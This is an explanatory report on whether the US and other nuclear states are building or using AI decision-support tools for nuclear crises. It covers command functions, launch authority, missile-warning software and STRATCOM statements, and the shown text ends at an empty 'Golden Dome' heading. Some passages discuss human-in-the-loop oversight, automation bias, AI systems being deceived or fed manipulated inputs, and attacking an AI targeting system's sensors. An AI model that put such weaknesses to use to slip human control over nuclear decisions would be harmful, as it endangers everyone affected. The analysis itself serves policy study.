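# Are governments building or using AI decision-support tools for nuclear crises?

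## What such a tool would do, and what counts as evidence that one exists

Nine states have nuclear weapons. In each, one person or a small group would decide whether to use them, and might have only minutes to do so. A decision-support tool is software that gathers, interprets or forecasts information, or proposes options, for a human who decides. Armed forces already use such tools built on artificial intelligence (AI) in conventional war. A nuclear crisis is a confrontation in which at least one side has nuclear weapons and leaders see their use as a real possibility. A tool for such a crisis might assess for a president whether a missile warning is real, forecast how an opponent would respond to a strike, or draft alternatives to the existing war plans. It is hard to establish whether any government is building or using one, because much of the evidence is secret and much of the public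 discussion conflates technologies and tasks that have little in common.

### From warning to order

The United States publishes more than other nuclear powers about its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system. NC3 covers the people, procedures, sensors, computers and communications through which a state detects attack, decides on nuclear use and directs its nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate American systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* lists five functions for NC3: detection, warning and attack characterisation; adaptive nuclear planning; decision-making conferencing; receiving and executing presidential orders; and managing and directing the forces. AI could contribute to all five, but only some of those contributions would help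 people make decisions.

If Russia launched a missile from a silo, infrared satellites would pick up the heat of its engines, and ground radars would then track it. Attack characterisation is the judgement whether the warning is real and, if so, who is attacking, with what, and where it will land. American practice requires two independent sources that work on different physical principles, typically infrared and radar. AI could most obviously help with data fusion, which combines reports from several sensors or sources into one picture. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes work on distinguishing real threats from space debris and solar reflections. A program that gave leaders an estimate of what was coming would count as crisis decision support.

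Planning comes next. A military aide stays near the president with a case that reportedly holds a book of ready-made strike plans. According to a Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority, the president can choose one or, if time permits, request an alternative from Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear operations and oversees the nuclear command system. Adaptive planning means changing strike options quickly when the situation differs from the prepared plans. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes AI that would keep generating and re-ranking strike options as intelligence arrived. This is the plainest form of decision support because the software proposes what to do.

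Conferencing is the secure calls in which the president, the defence secretary and senior commanders assess the warning and choose a response. Hays suggests that AI could model paths of escalation during these calls, simulate an adversary's reactions and identify options that nobody had raised, much like a wargame run in near real time. This is also crisis decision support, and Hays puts it in his highest risk class when leaders under time pressure treat the software's recommendations as authoritative.

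After the decision, the president proves his identity with codes, and command centres send short encrypted orders to bombers, submarines and missile crews. AI could detect jamming, reroute messages or catch an intruder in the network. These tasks are communications and cyber defence, and don't involve advising anyone. They could still do harm. Hays warns that automatic rerouting might cut a key decision-maker out of the exchange.

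Force management is even further from the decision. AI could predict when an antenna will fail, schedule repairs or play the enemy in training exercises, and Hays rates all of this as low risk. These categories would be harder to separate in practice, though. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, review a parallel Pentagon list of five functions and expect them to overlap in a crisis, as people work under time pressure and reconcile conflicting reports.

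What a tool could do depends a good deal on how much time leaders have. A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine close to the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts quoted by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. But Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who formerly ran the Pentagon's AI centre, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that leaders may have days or weeks in other crises. In the ten-minute case, almost all of a tool's value would lie in characterising the apparent attack quickly and reliably. A crisis that lasts two weeks leaves room for software that reads intelligence reports and forecasts what the other side will do.

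### Advice and launch authority

None of these tools would need the power to launch anything. Launch authority is the legal power to order the use of nuclear weapons, and in the United States the president alone holds it. *All the King's Weapons*, from the Federation of American Scientists, recounts that the National Security Council put that into policy in 1948. The president may consult the military but does not need its agreement. General John Hyten told a congressional confirmation hearing that his job as head of STRATCOM would be to give advice. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch, not the chain of command. A decision-support tool would have roughly the same role as Hyten and Milley. A government could therefore buy one and still sincerely insist that only a human will ever order a launch.

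A "human in the loop" rule requires a person to take a positive action before a given step happens, so its effect depends on which step it covers. Since 2022, the United States has promised a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. Because it includes "informing," the promise covers warning and advice as well as launch. Even so, an analyst who clicks to approve a machine's assessment would seem to satisfy it.

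Whether that click is a meaningful check depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) separates errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine raised no alert, from errors of commission, where they act on its bad advice. It also cites an earlier finding that people made more of these errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. That is a problem for nuclear warning, where constant accuracy would be a requirement.

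People can also err by distrusting a machine that is right, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Hays cites the same shootdown as a warning that automated speed can leave too little time for deliberation, so the incident doesn't clearly support either lesson.

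Kahn and colleagues' own experiment is mildly reassuring. They asked 236 cadets at the West Point military academy to identify a target, gave them advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and then let them change their answer. The cadets were less prone to bias than a comparable sample of 702 people from nine countries. But this is weak evidence about how a president would act in a nuclear crisis, because it comes from an online-style exercise that took a median of 12 minutes, with students who are decades away from senior command.

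### Three technologies under one name

A report that a state has "AI in its nuclear command system" may refer to rule-based automation, machine learning or language models. These three work and fail in different ways.

Rule-based automation follows instructions written by programmers, so the same input always gives the same output. American air-defence and missile-warning computers have worked this way since the 1950s. Saltini and colleagues list what they take to be the modern equivalents: software that turns raw sensor feeds into a threat assessment, automatic readiness reports, pre-programmed drafting of launch messages, and "decision-assistance software" that shows leaders their options and the consequences. Their evidence for the decision-assistance software is thin. They cite the Pentagon's Physical Security Enterprise and Analysis Group, which works on protecting weapons and sites,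 and they acknowledge inferring some of their account because so much is classified. If they are right, decision support in the loose sense has been part of nuclear command for years, and the open question is about newer software.

Machine learning replaces hand-written rules with patterns that a program extracts from data. Engineers might train a model on infrared or radar recordings to pick out a missile's exhaust plume. The output is usually narrow, such as a label, a track or a probability. A language model is trained on large amounts of text and can summarise, answer questions and propose plans. Unlike a plume detector, it could write the president's briefing or argue about what an opponent intends. It can also state falsehoods fluently, a failure known as hallucination. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons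 Command* lists hallucination and automation bias among the hazards to manage as AI enters warning sensors and decision-support tools.

Writers disagree about which of these systems count as AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes missile-warning systems as relying on "rule-based AI". *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition on which an AI system learns from data, which would exclude a fixed set of rules. The common remark that nuclear states have used AI for decades is therefore true only if rule-based systems count as AI. Either way, it doesn't show whether any state has used a language model in nuclear command. *Stop Saying "AI"* recommends naming the specific system where possible, because a criticism of one type often doesn't apply to another. That seems right for nuclear command,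 since hallucination is a serious problem for a chatbot but doesn't affect a trajectory calculator.

### What would prove that a tool exists

A tool can be at any of four stages of development: stated interest, such as an idea in a speech; funded research; a prototype or contract; or fielded use, such as a program on a duty officer's screen. Each stage produces its own kind of document. The American system produces many of these documents for ordinary aircraft and satellites, as the examples below show. Most of the examples come from the Congressional Research Service.

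| Stage | Document that would prove it | What such a document looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Stated interest | Speech, testimony, strategy paper | The 2022 review's plan for "advanced decision support technology" |
| Funded research | Research line in a budget, with a sum attached | A line for the tool like the $1.3 billion that the 2026 request included for new strategic communications satellites |
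| Prototype or contract | Solicitation, contract award, test report | The Pentagon's April 2024 announcement that Sierra Nevada Corporation had won the contract for a new airborne command post |
| Fielded use | Official statement that operators use it | The STRATCOM commander's February 2024 testimony that a satellite constellation was "fully deployed" |

Each document is evidence only of the stage it records. The 2022 phrase about decision support does not mention AI. A budget request does not show that a program has been funded, because Congress can refuse it. In December 2025 the Air Force announced an industry day about new equipment for the current missions of the Navy's E-6B, a flying command post and radio relay. The announcement indicates what the Air Force may buy but does not commit it to buying anything. A document must also connect the tool with nuclear command, so a contract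 for AI in general, or for AI somewhere in the armed forces, is not enough.

Experts who skip these steps reach opposite conclusions from much the same material. In July 2025 Saltini and colleagues judged it "highly likely" that cutting-edge AI was already being integrated into the American nuclear command system. They relied on STRATCOM's statements and on research partnerships between AI companies and the national weapons laboratories, which design and maintain warheads but do not run the command system. They also expected AI in the next version of a naval data link, although they noted that its maker, BAE Systems, does not mention AI. Two months later Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems or into formal decision procedures. That goes too far the other way, since he quotes STRATCOM's commander promising to use AI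 "to enable and accelerate decision-making". Hays was more careful in January 2026, writing that STRATCOM had begun exploring such uses but that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision nodes. The documents cited in these papers establish stated interest and research in a neighbouring field.

Even the directives that govern how the Pentagon certifies equipment for nuclear command are classified, as Hays notes, so a deployed tool could exist without any public record. Where documents are missing, this secrecy is a reason to leave the question open rather than to assume that a tool exists.

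### Hard cases

It makes more sense to class a radar filter that removes false tracks, such as birds or debris, before an operator sees the screen as warning automation, and to reserve "crisis decision support" for software that offers a judgement about the attack itself, such as whether it is real, which country it comes from or where it will hit. The filter does fit a literal reading of the definition of decision support, because it processes information for a human. But so would every warning radar with automatic signal processing, which would make the question of whether such tools exist trivial. If the filter discards a real missile, it makes an error of omission that nobody further up can catch unless another sensor sees the launch.

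A planning tool built for conventional war is harder to classify. The best-known example is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which speeds up targeting. If commanders used such a tool to choose targets in a war with China or Russia, its suggestions could include radars or command posts that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and a strike on those might look like the start of a nuclear attack. The institutional separation between conventional and nuclear systems is also weak. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that JADC2, the Pentagon's strategy for linking its forces through shared data and AI, lists integrating nuclear command as one of its five lines of effort. A conventional tool counts as decision support in a nuclear crisis when there is evidence that staffs use it in one, but it does not count as a nuclear decision-support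 programme, and a contract for it is not evidence that such a programme exists.

Finally, a president's adviser might ask a chatbot during a standoff how the other side is likely to interpret a naval blockade, then use the answer in a memo. The language model would be providing crisis decision support, but without a programme, budget line or certification, so the four stages hardly apply. Shanahan thinks general-purpose chatbots pose a more immediate and underestimated risk than tools inside the command system, because leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they are reading. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Without such a rule, evidence of this use would have to come from chat logs, leaks or memoirs.

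## The United States: AI at Strategic Command

STRATCOM uses AI to help plan logistics, and its commanders have said since 2024 that they want AI to speed up human decisions. No known public document shows that the command has an AI tool for advising leaders in a nuclear crisis. The commanders often talk about all of STRATCOM's work at once, and much of that work isn't nuclear, so their remarks about AI may not be about nuclear decisions. In his October 2025 answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, Correll, then the nominee to lead the command, listed six responsibilities: strategic deterrence, nuclear operations, nuclear command and control, global strike, missile threat assessment, and operations in the electromagnetic spectrum, which include jamming.

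### From "will use" to "integral"

Correll's predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, began the public push for AI in October 2024 with a speech at DoDIIS Worldwide, a conference for defence intelligence staff. He said AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture" (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*). "Decision advantage" is Pentagon jargon for making better and faster decisions than an opponent. Hays cites the same speech when discussing "predictive intelligence", meaning software that identifies a threat before human operators can.

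Five months later, in his annual posture statement to the Senate, *Testimony of General Anthony J. Cotton*, Cotton promised that STRATCOM "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate human decision-making" (ML is machine learning). In the same passage, he said the command still needed data scientists with AI expertise and advanced computing platforms at several classification levels. He also saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture," which suggests that STRATCOM had not yet adopted it there.

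The same passage describes one actual project, the Cyber Instrumentation Pilot, which Congress had directed and STRATCOM led. Its purpose was to create a standard way of protecting the nuclear command system's networks, whatever hardware a site uses. Cotton wanted the wider cybersecurity effort to use AI and data analytics so that staff would understand what was happening on the networks and respond in time, but he didn't say that the pilot itself used AI. If it does, the AI is used to detect hackers, not to assess missile warnings or choose a response.

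In his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee that October, Correll didn't mention AI in any of his replies to the eleven questions on nuclear command. The closest he came was saying he would explore "all possible technologies" to keep the network resilient. The senators hadn't asked about AI, so the omission isn't strong evidence of anything. Elsewhere, he wrote that STRATCOM was building an "automated and AI-ready capability" to give forces a better picture of the electromagnetic environment, and that he wanted senior officers to understand AI's advantages and limits.

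In the 2026 posture statement, Correll described AI as already "integral" to STRATCOM's mission and credited it with helping to expand leaders' decision space, roughly the time and range of options they have before they must choose. Cotton had written a year earlier that modernisation would "expand Presidential decision space", but he was describing the whole effort to replace ageing equipment, improve missile warning and upgrade the links for top-level conferences.

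The shift from "will use" to "integral" suggests that STRATCOM was using more AI than before, and Correll's later remarks support this for some kinds of work. But "integral" doesn't identify a system or a task. The word would be a fair description even if the command used AI widely in logistics and spectrum work but not yet in nuclear planning.

### What Correll described in June and August 2026

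DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* gives the most concrete account of AI in use at STRATCOM. In June 2026 Correll gave a joint interview with General Randall Reed, head of Transportation Command, which moves American forces around the world. They said their teams were increasingly using AI to plan routes and manage assets. Reed's command also uses it to predict how weather and sea conditions will delay or speed up a movement. Correll said AI was letting his staff "accelerate decision loops" faster than adversaries could.

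The headline about war plans overstates what the examples show. Reed said AI lets his staff give Correll transport options sooner, so Correll can develop his own military options more quickly. The software therefore helps with an input to a STRATCOM plan. Neither officer described software that selects nuclear targets or recommends whether to strike.

An AI logistics tool could still matter in a nuclear crisis. Cotton called bombers a "flexible and recallable option" for dealing with escalation, and he considered a robust tanker fleet essential to all of STRATCOM's missions. If AI helped decide where tankers should go, it could affect how quickly bombers moved, and an opponent might notice those movements. This scenario is plausible, though neither commander gave it as an example.

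Correll went further in August 2026, at the same intelligence conference Cotton had addressed in 2024. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he said AI could provide decision-support tools at the strategic level and wargaming systems that quickly model missions. He also thought it could give leaders more warning by flagging signs of change long before a human analyst would spot them. He said the first nation to harness AI responsibly for sensing, analysis, planning, logistics and command would gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage".

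This is the closest that Correll's public remarks come to the subject of crisis advice, but he was describing what AI can do, not announcing a product. In the same speech he complained that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in integrating new technology, because programmes often fail to mature and intelligence data stays within separate agencies. He wanted more tools to progress from demonstrations to systems that a commander would refuse to deploy without.

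Correll's remark about wargaming is particularly ambiguous because he did not say whether he meant training or crisis decision support. STRATCOM already sponsors two wargames a year on political and military decision-making, and Cotton described them in 2025 without mentioning AI. Software that models missions quickly could improve these training exercises or let staff run more of them. The same software could also support decisions during a real confrontation, with the results going to the commander who advises the president.

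He also warned that other states are experimenting with deepfakes and AI-assisted influence campaigns meant to affect government decisions, according to Breaking Defense's *No such thing as a regional conflict anymore, STRATCOM chief says* (2026). He said the aim is to "constrain political decision space", which complicates the claim that AI expands that space. A tool that summarised news and intelligence for leaders in a crisis would have to handle material that an opponent had made to mislead them, and might pass some of it on in a more authoritative form.

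### The promise about humans

In March 2025 Cotton repeated the formal US promise to keep a human in the loop, which covers the information and advice that reach the president and the orders that follow. He also wrote that AI would remain subordinate to human authority and accountability.

In June 2026, Correll told DefenseScoop that STRATCOM would be "very deliberate" about the technology it used with nuclear forces and would keep a human in the loop "for decision-making". In August, he said that AI would not replace humans for key decisions, according to GovCIO Media.

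The difference matters if the words are taken literally. A program might read incoming reports, discard most of them, and send three draft options straight to the president. That would satisfy the June version, because a human still makes the decision. It would be much harder to reconcile with Cotton's version, because no human took a positive action in informing the president. "Key decisions" is looser still, because someone has to say which decisions are key. But an interview answer doesn't replace a formal commitment, and Correll's choice of words isn't enough to show a change of policy.

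### Enthusiasm at STRATCOM and doubts outside it

Officers at Air Force Global Strike Command have also said that they want AI in the next nuclear command system. Their view carries weight because their command runs much of the nuclear force. Correll told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Global Strike commander is his single point of contact for the bombers and land-based missiles, two of the three legs of the nuclear force, and for 68% of nuclear command and control systems. But the officers' statements only express interest in AI, and they suggest that the officers don't think the present system has what they want.

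Outside analysts see less movement than the commanders' language implies. Hays took Cotton's 2025 statement as a sign of "greater momentum" towards AI in nuclear command. But he thought the lack of an explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision nodes reflected both prudence and "persistent strategic ambivalence".

Scharre and Depp (2026) were blunter in June, writing in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that integrating AI into nuclear operations was one Pentagon concern among many and was "clearly taking a back seat". They said the department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used it to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. Nuclear work was continuing, and their example was AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command, where Cotton had described an actual project 15 months earlier.

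Correll's term "integral" and Scharre and Depp's term "back seat" can both be accurate. The uses Correll described in June, routing and asset management, belong to the general military planning that Scharre and Depp identify as the department's priority. Strategic Command has six missions, and it could depend on AI for some of them while barely using it for nuclear decisions. If Scharre and Depp are wrong, the most likely reason is that classified work on nuclear planning would be hard for outside analysts to see.

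Conventional and nuclear planning are also getting closer together. In 2025 Cotton described a two-year test in which STRATCOM worked with seven other commands, the Joint Staff and three of the armed services on how to combine nuclear and conventional options. Planners were supposed to be able to refine the resulting concept in a crisis. If they build such options with ordinary military software, AI intended for conventional war could shape part of what STRATCOM offers a president. No source shows that this has happened, but it could happen without anyone approving a nuclear AI programme.

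### Where a programme would leave a trace

STRATCOM's own budget reveals little about AI spending. According to the Congressional Research Service, a combatant command's budget mostly covers its headquarters and mission support, while the armed services pay for forces and equipment. The Air Force requested $593.5 million for STRATCOM's headquarters operations in fiscal year 2026, about 13% more than the $524.1 million it requested the year before. The figures don't show whether any of the increase is for AI. The headquarters budget could cover the data scientists Cotton wanted without listing them separately.

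STRATCOM's NC3 Enterprise Center oversees the nuclear command system, handles systems engineering and writes the requirements for the next generation of equipment, but it doesn't buy that equipment. The Senate Armed Services Committee asked Correll whether the centre should have a limited power to acquire systems or to test concepts that the services wouldn't normally take on. He said it should not have acquisition authority, although it was seeking a larger role in deciding which new technologies and experiments come first. Because responsibility for modernisation is divided in this way, a contract for an AI planning tool would probably come from a service or a defence agency.

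AI might appear in the centre's requirements before it appears in any contract. Cotton reported that STRATCOM had published three "initial capabilities documents" for nuclear command, which set out what a future system must be able to do, in the previous year and expected to publish six more in the 2025 fiscal year. According to his summary, the documents cover interoperability, adaptability and assured command under all conditions. Adaptability might include faster replanning with AI, but the summary isn't detailed enough to tell.

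Cotton also wrote that STRATCOM was exploring new technologies with the national laboratories, universities and industry through prototypes and demonstrations. He didn't identify any of them as AI. The laboratories' partnerships with AI companies don't show that this work for STRATCOM involves AI.

STRATCOM prepares strategic war plans on a computer system called the Integrated Strategic Planning and Analysis Network (ISPAN). An AI tool that proposed nuclear strike options would have to connect to ISPAN or replace part of it, so AI work on ISPAN would be the most direct evidence of such a tool. No known public budget line, solicitation or contract describes such work. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the details of nuclear planning are among the government's most closely guarded secrets. However, the public record does not support the claim that AI is already helping to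 write American nuclear war plans.

Hays looked for Pentagon AI projects that could be relevant to nuclear command, and his list is instructive because the connections are so indirect:

- The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System uses AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and attacking it. Hays notes that the Air Force has not formally incorporated it into nuclear operations.
- The Pentagon's wider effort to link its sensors, weapons and command posts is focused on conventional operations, though some of the same tools would be useful for nuclear forces.
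- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, has worked on managing swarms of autonomous machines and on certifying that AI behaves properly in unfamiliar or hostile conditions.
- DARPA is also developing software agents that defend important networks against cyberattack.

The certification work may be the most important of the four for a future nuclear tool, because nobody could responsibly trust an AI adviser without a way to check how it behaves in situations its designers never saw. But none of them is a nuclear planning programme. Hays also mentions AI experiments in missile defence and sensor analysis, which belong with missile-warning software.

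### The Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, American researchers on the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment explored using AI to rework nuclear war plans. They aimed to have AI turn reconnaissance data into nuclear targeting plans.

Planners normally work out a nuclear strike in advance, against targets whose positions they know. A war would soon make parts of that plan obsolete, because some targets would have moved and some of the weapons assigned to them might have been destroyed. To revise the plan, someone has to find the new target, choose a surviving weapon that can reach it, and check that the new strike won't interfere with others. A program that could do most of this quickly would give commanders options that the prepared plan didn't contain.

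The AI of that period relied heavily on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow problem. Hays still includes them among the techniques that might support leaders on specific, bounded tasks. Expert systems can't interpret an unfamiliar political situation, but retargeting was a reasonable candidate for them because it is closer to a large scheduling problem.

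There seems to be no good public account of how well the experiment's software worked or whether war planners ever adopted it. The experiment shows that the government was interested enough to try AI for nuclear targeting, but it doesn't prove that the United States has been using it since the Cold War.

The need for quick replanning outlived it. U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM) was created in 1992, and its *Operational Requirements Documents for USSTRATCOM Strategic War Planning System*, which covers ISPAN's predecessor, has separate headings for "deliberate" planning, done in advance, and "adaptive" planning. The headings show that planners wanted adaptive planning but not how they intended to do it, and conventional software can support it.

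A modern version would revive an argument about whether such a tool makes war more likely. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports on three workshops that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, held in 2017 with specialists in AI and nuclear security. Participants discussed whether AI could find and target an opponent's retaliatory forces, which deter attack because some of them are likely to survive it. If AI could reliably find mobile missiles and feed their positions into a strike plan, the country that owns them might fear losing them and be tempted to fire first.

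The specialists disagreed about whether AI could do the job. A group of mostly nuclear experts thought it could. A second group, which included a prominent expert on AI-generated fakes, thought that most machine-learning systems are inherently open to deception, so a state could hide its launchers by deceiving them. At a later workshop, participants asked how they would defeat such a system suggested attacking its sensors and communications rather than the AI itself.

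Geist and Lohn argue that the tool could be destabilising even if the sceptics were right, because an opponent only has to believe that it works. They add that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already works. STRATCOM's choice of words therefore has some importance in itself. When its commander says that AI is "integral" to the mission, officers in Moscow and Beijing also read the statement, and they can't check whether he means tanker routes or missile targets.

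The same workshops considered an AI adviser with no connection to the launchers, which is close to what Correll described in August 2026. Some participants wanted strategic nuclear advice kept under strict human control, and others called that unrealistic. Geist and Lohn thought AI could plausibly handle at least some of the task by 2040, a judgement that predates today's language models. They wrote that a proven adviser might reduce human error, but many of the experts feared that an opponent could hack it, corrupt its training data or manipulate its inputs.

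Hays puts AI-generated strike packages in his highest risk class if people act on them without senior human review. The Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment's basic idea allows for review, since officers could examine every proposed change. But checking the changes properly takes time, which reduces the value of a tool built to save time in a nuclear war.

### How far each activity has got

The table below gives the highest stage that public evidence supports, so secret work could be further along. It counts the cyber pilot as a prototype, but the public description doesn't establish that the pilot already includes AI. The spectrum software is under development and "AI-ready", which may mean only that engineers can add AI later.

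| Activity | Evidence | Stage of development | Would it advise leaders in a nuclear crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for routing and asset management | Correll and Reed in DefenseScoop, June 2026 | Fielded use | Only indirectly, through the movement of forces |
| Cybersecurity of nuclear command | Cotton, 2025; Scharre and Depp, 2026 | Prototype, with the extent of AI unclear | No |
| Software for the electromagnetic picture | Correll's answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, 2025 | Prototype, "AI-ready" | No nuclear role described |
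| Strategic decision-support and wargaming tools | Correll in GovCIO Media, August 2026 | Stated interest | Yes, if staff used them during a crisis |
| AI in the next nuclear command system | Cotton, 2025; Global Strike Command officers | Stated interest | Depends on the task |
| AI in ISPAN | No known public document | None established | Yes, if it proposed strike options |
| Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment | Historical accounts of its aim | Funded research, now ended | Yes, by proposing new targeting plans |

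## The United States: AI in missile warning

The best evidence of AI use in the American nuclear command system comes from missile warning. In September 2025, a Space Force squadron in Colorado accepted new software for processing data from missile-warning satellites, and its developer says it uses machine learning throughout. The software detects and tracks missiles, but nothing public suggests that it judges whether a launch is an attack on the United States or advises anyone on a response. A year later, the Pentagon asked companies for software that would come closer to doing that, but no contract has become public.

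### From a launch to a conference call

A ballistic missile's engines burn for a few minutes and give off enough heat for an infrared satellite to detect them from about 36,000 kilometres up. The United States launched its first Defense Support Program warning satellite in 1970 and retired the last two in September 2026 (Albon 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). The program's successor, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), now does most of the satellite detection. The satellites send their readings to the ground, where software picks out bright moving spots and joins successive sightings into a "track" with a speed and a direction. Crews at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado then assess whether the track is a missile.

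Radars detect a missile later than satellites do, because it must first climb above their horizon. Radar sites include Cape Cod in Massachusetts and Clear in Alaska, where Combat Forces Command, the Space Force's operational arm, accepted a new long-range radar for warning and tracking in December 2025. Because radars detect reflected radio waves instead of heat, sunlight glinting off a cloud, which might cause a false alarm from a satellite, shouldn't produce a matching radar echo.

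Computers have long processed much of the sensor data before it reaches an officer. Saltini and colleagues describe the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system, which combines the raw data and calculates each missile's path, likely impact point and time to target. It raises an alert when the data cross preset thresholds, such as a strong enough heat signature. None of this requires machine learning. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, calls the present systems "semi-automated", meaning that machines detect and track missiles and human operators interpret the results.

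The assessment then goes to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters, and to the Pentagon's command centre, which sets up the conference calls. Around 1980 these calls had three levels. Duty officers held a missile display conference to discuss an odd reading, more senior commanders joined for a threat assessment conference, and the president would have joined for a missile attack conference. Almost every alarm ended at the first level.

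### Northrop Grumman's filter for false tracks

Sodders (2023) reported in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that Space Force staff track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. A "false alarm" here is a track that somebody has to examine and dismiss, not a warning that reaches the Pentagon.

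Anita McCorvey, who directs the office that maintains the warning satellites, proposed using machine learning to reduce the number of false tracks. In 2022 her team's idea won $3 million of its $5.4 million budget in an internal Space Force competition. The defence contractor Northrop Grumman developed the software, which was trained on archived real and false tracks and assesses new ones on features such as speed and altitude. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, it cut the false ones by 80% without discarding any real events.

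That last result offers limited reassurance because Sodders doesn't say how many of the tracks were real. If the trial had the usual mix of 1,200 false tracks to one real one, only about 80 were real, and a filter that misses 1% of missiles would have a nearly even chance of catching all 80.

It is also unclear what happens to a track that the software rejects. Sodders wrote that the aim was to reduce the false events "presented to operators". But Northrop's John Stengel told C4ISRNET, a defence technology news site, in January 2024 that the system would mark a doubtful object and still show it to the operator, who would decide. In Stengel's version, the operator could catch a mistake by the software, but the system would save less work.

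According to both reports, the software was due to be ready in early 2025, and Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* reported that it would go into the SBIRS ground stations that year. Northrop Grumman's product page, *Ground Systems*, calls it a "concept" and gives the reduction in false missile tracks as 70%, but the page may be old, since it describes a 2025 satellite deployment as still to come. On the public evidence, the filter is a prototype, and there is no confirmation that it has entered service.

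### The warning software now in use

The evidence for fielded AI is stronger for FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), the new ground system for the warning satellites. Space Operations Command, which then ran the Space Force's operational units, announced that the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley had accepted the second FORGE delivery on 23 September 2025. The delivery included new software for processing the satellites' data. The squadron's parent unit handles both strategic warning, which covers nuclear attack on the United States, and warning of missiles in regional wars.

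SciTec (2025), the company that wrote the processing software, said it delivered "AI/ML throughout the stack" and that this made the system sensitive enough to detect "more and stealthier threats sooner". Neither Space Operations Command nor Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, mentioned AI when announcing the same delivery. SciTec had a commercial reason to use the term, since it had announced ten days earlier that Firefly Aerospace, a rocket company, intended to buy it. But SciTec also knows what is in its own code, so machine learning is probably in operational use in American nuclear warning, at the stage where software turns infrared images into tracks. Outsiders probably can't tell how much depends on it.

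Stengel, discussing Northrop's filter, pointed out that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. More sensitive processing should do the same, unless a later step removes the extra tracks.

The system is still growing, but the additions automate missile warning rather than support decisions in a crisis. Space Systems Command gave SciTec a further contract, worth $259 million, in April 2025 to extend the FORGE framework. *Firefly’s SciTec Strengthens Space Force Missile Warning With New GEO Sensor Data* (Griffith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company added infrared data from satellites in geosynchronous orbit, where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation.

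### The Defense Innovation Unit's fusion engine

The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, has issued a call for proposals titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The office wants AI that would merge radar and satellite data with live video and classified intelligence reports. The software would have to attribute events to "specific threat actors, platforms, or patterns", attach a confidence score to each alert, and show which data the alert came from. Proposals are due on 24 September 2026.

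Working out who launched a missile is part of attack characterisation, so this tool would count as crisis decision support if the nuclear warning system used it. The call doesn't mention nuclear command. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the project as missile defence, whereas Agahi cites it as an example of the military exploring AI for early warning. Peck's reading fits the specification better, because the unit wants results on screen within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably two. That speed matters much more to someone aiming an interceptor than to a president with several minutes to decide. Still, some of the same satellites and radars serve both missile defence and nuclear warning, so software built for the first could be used for the second.

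The alerts are meant to support three modes: an analyst handles each one, a person supervises and can step in, or the process runs automatically. Full automation would be hard to reconcile with the US promise to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president, though it would be ordinary in a system that only aimed interceptors.

A separate effort, Project Hydra, will link the Space Force's existing ground systems so they can share data. DefenseScoop's *DIU, Space Force tap 3 companies for tactical C2 prototyping effort* (2026) names Anduril, DRS Raft and Snowflake as the contractors. Snowflake said its part would use AI-driven analysis to build a "common tactical picture". The project has no stated connection with nuclear warning.

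### Golden Dome

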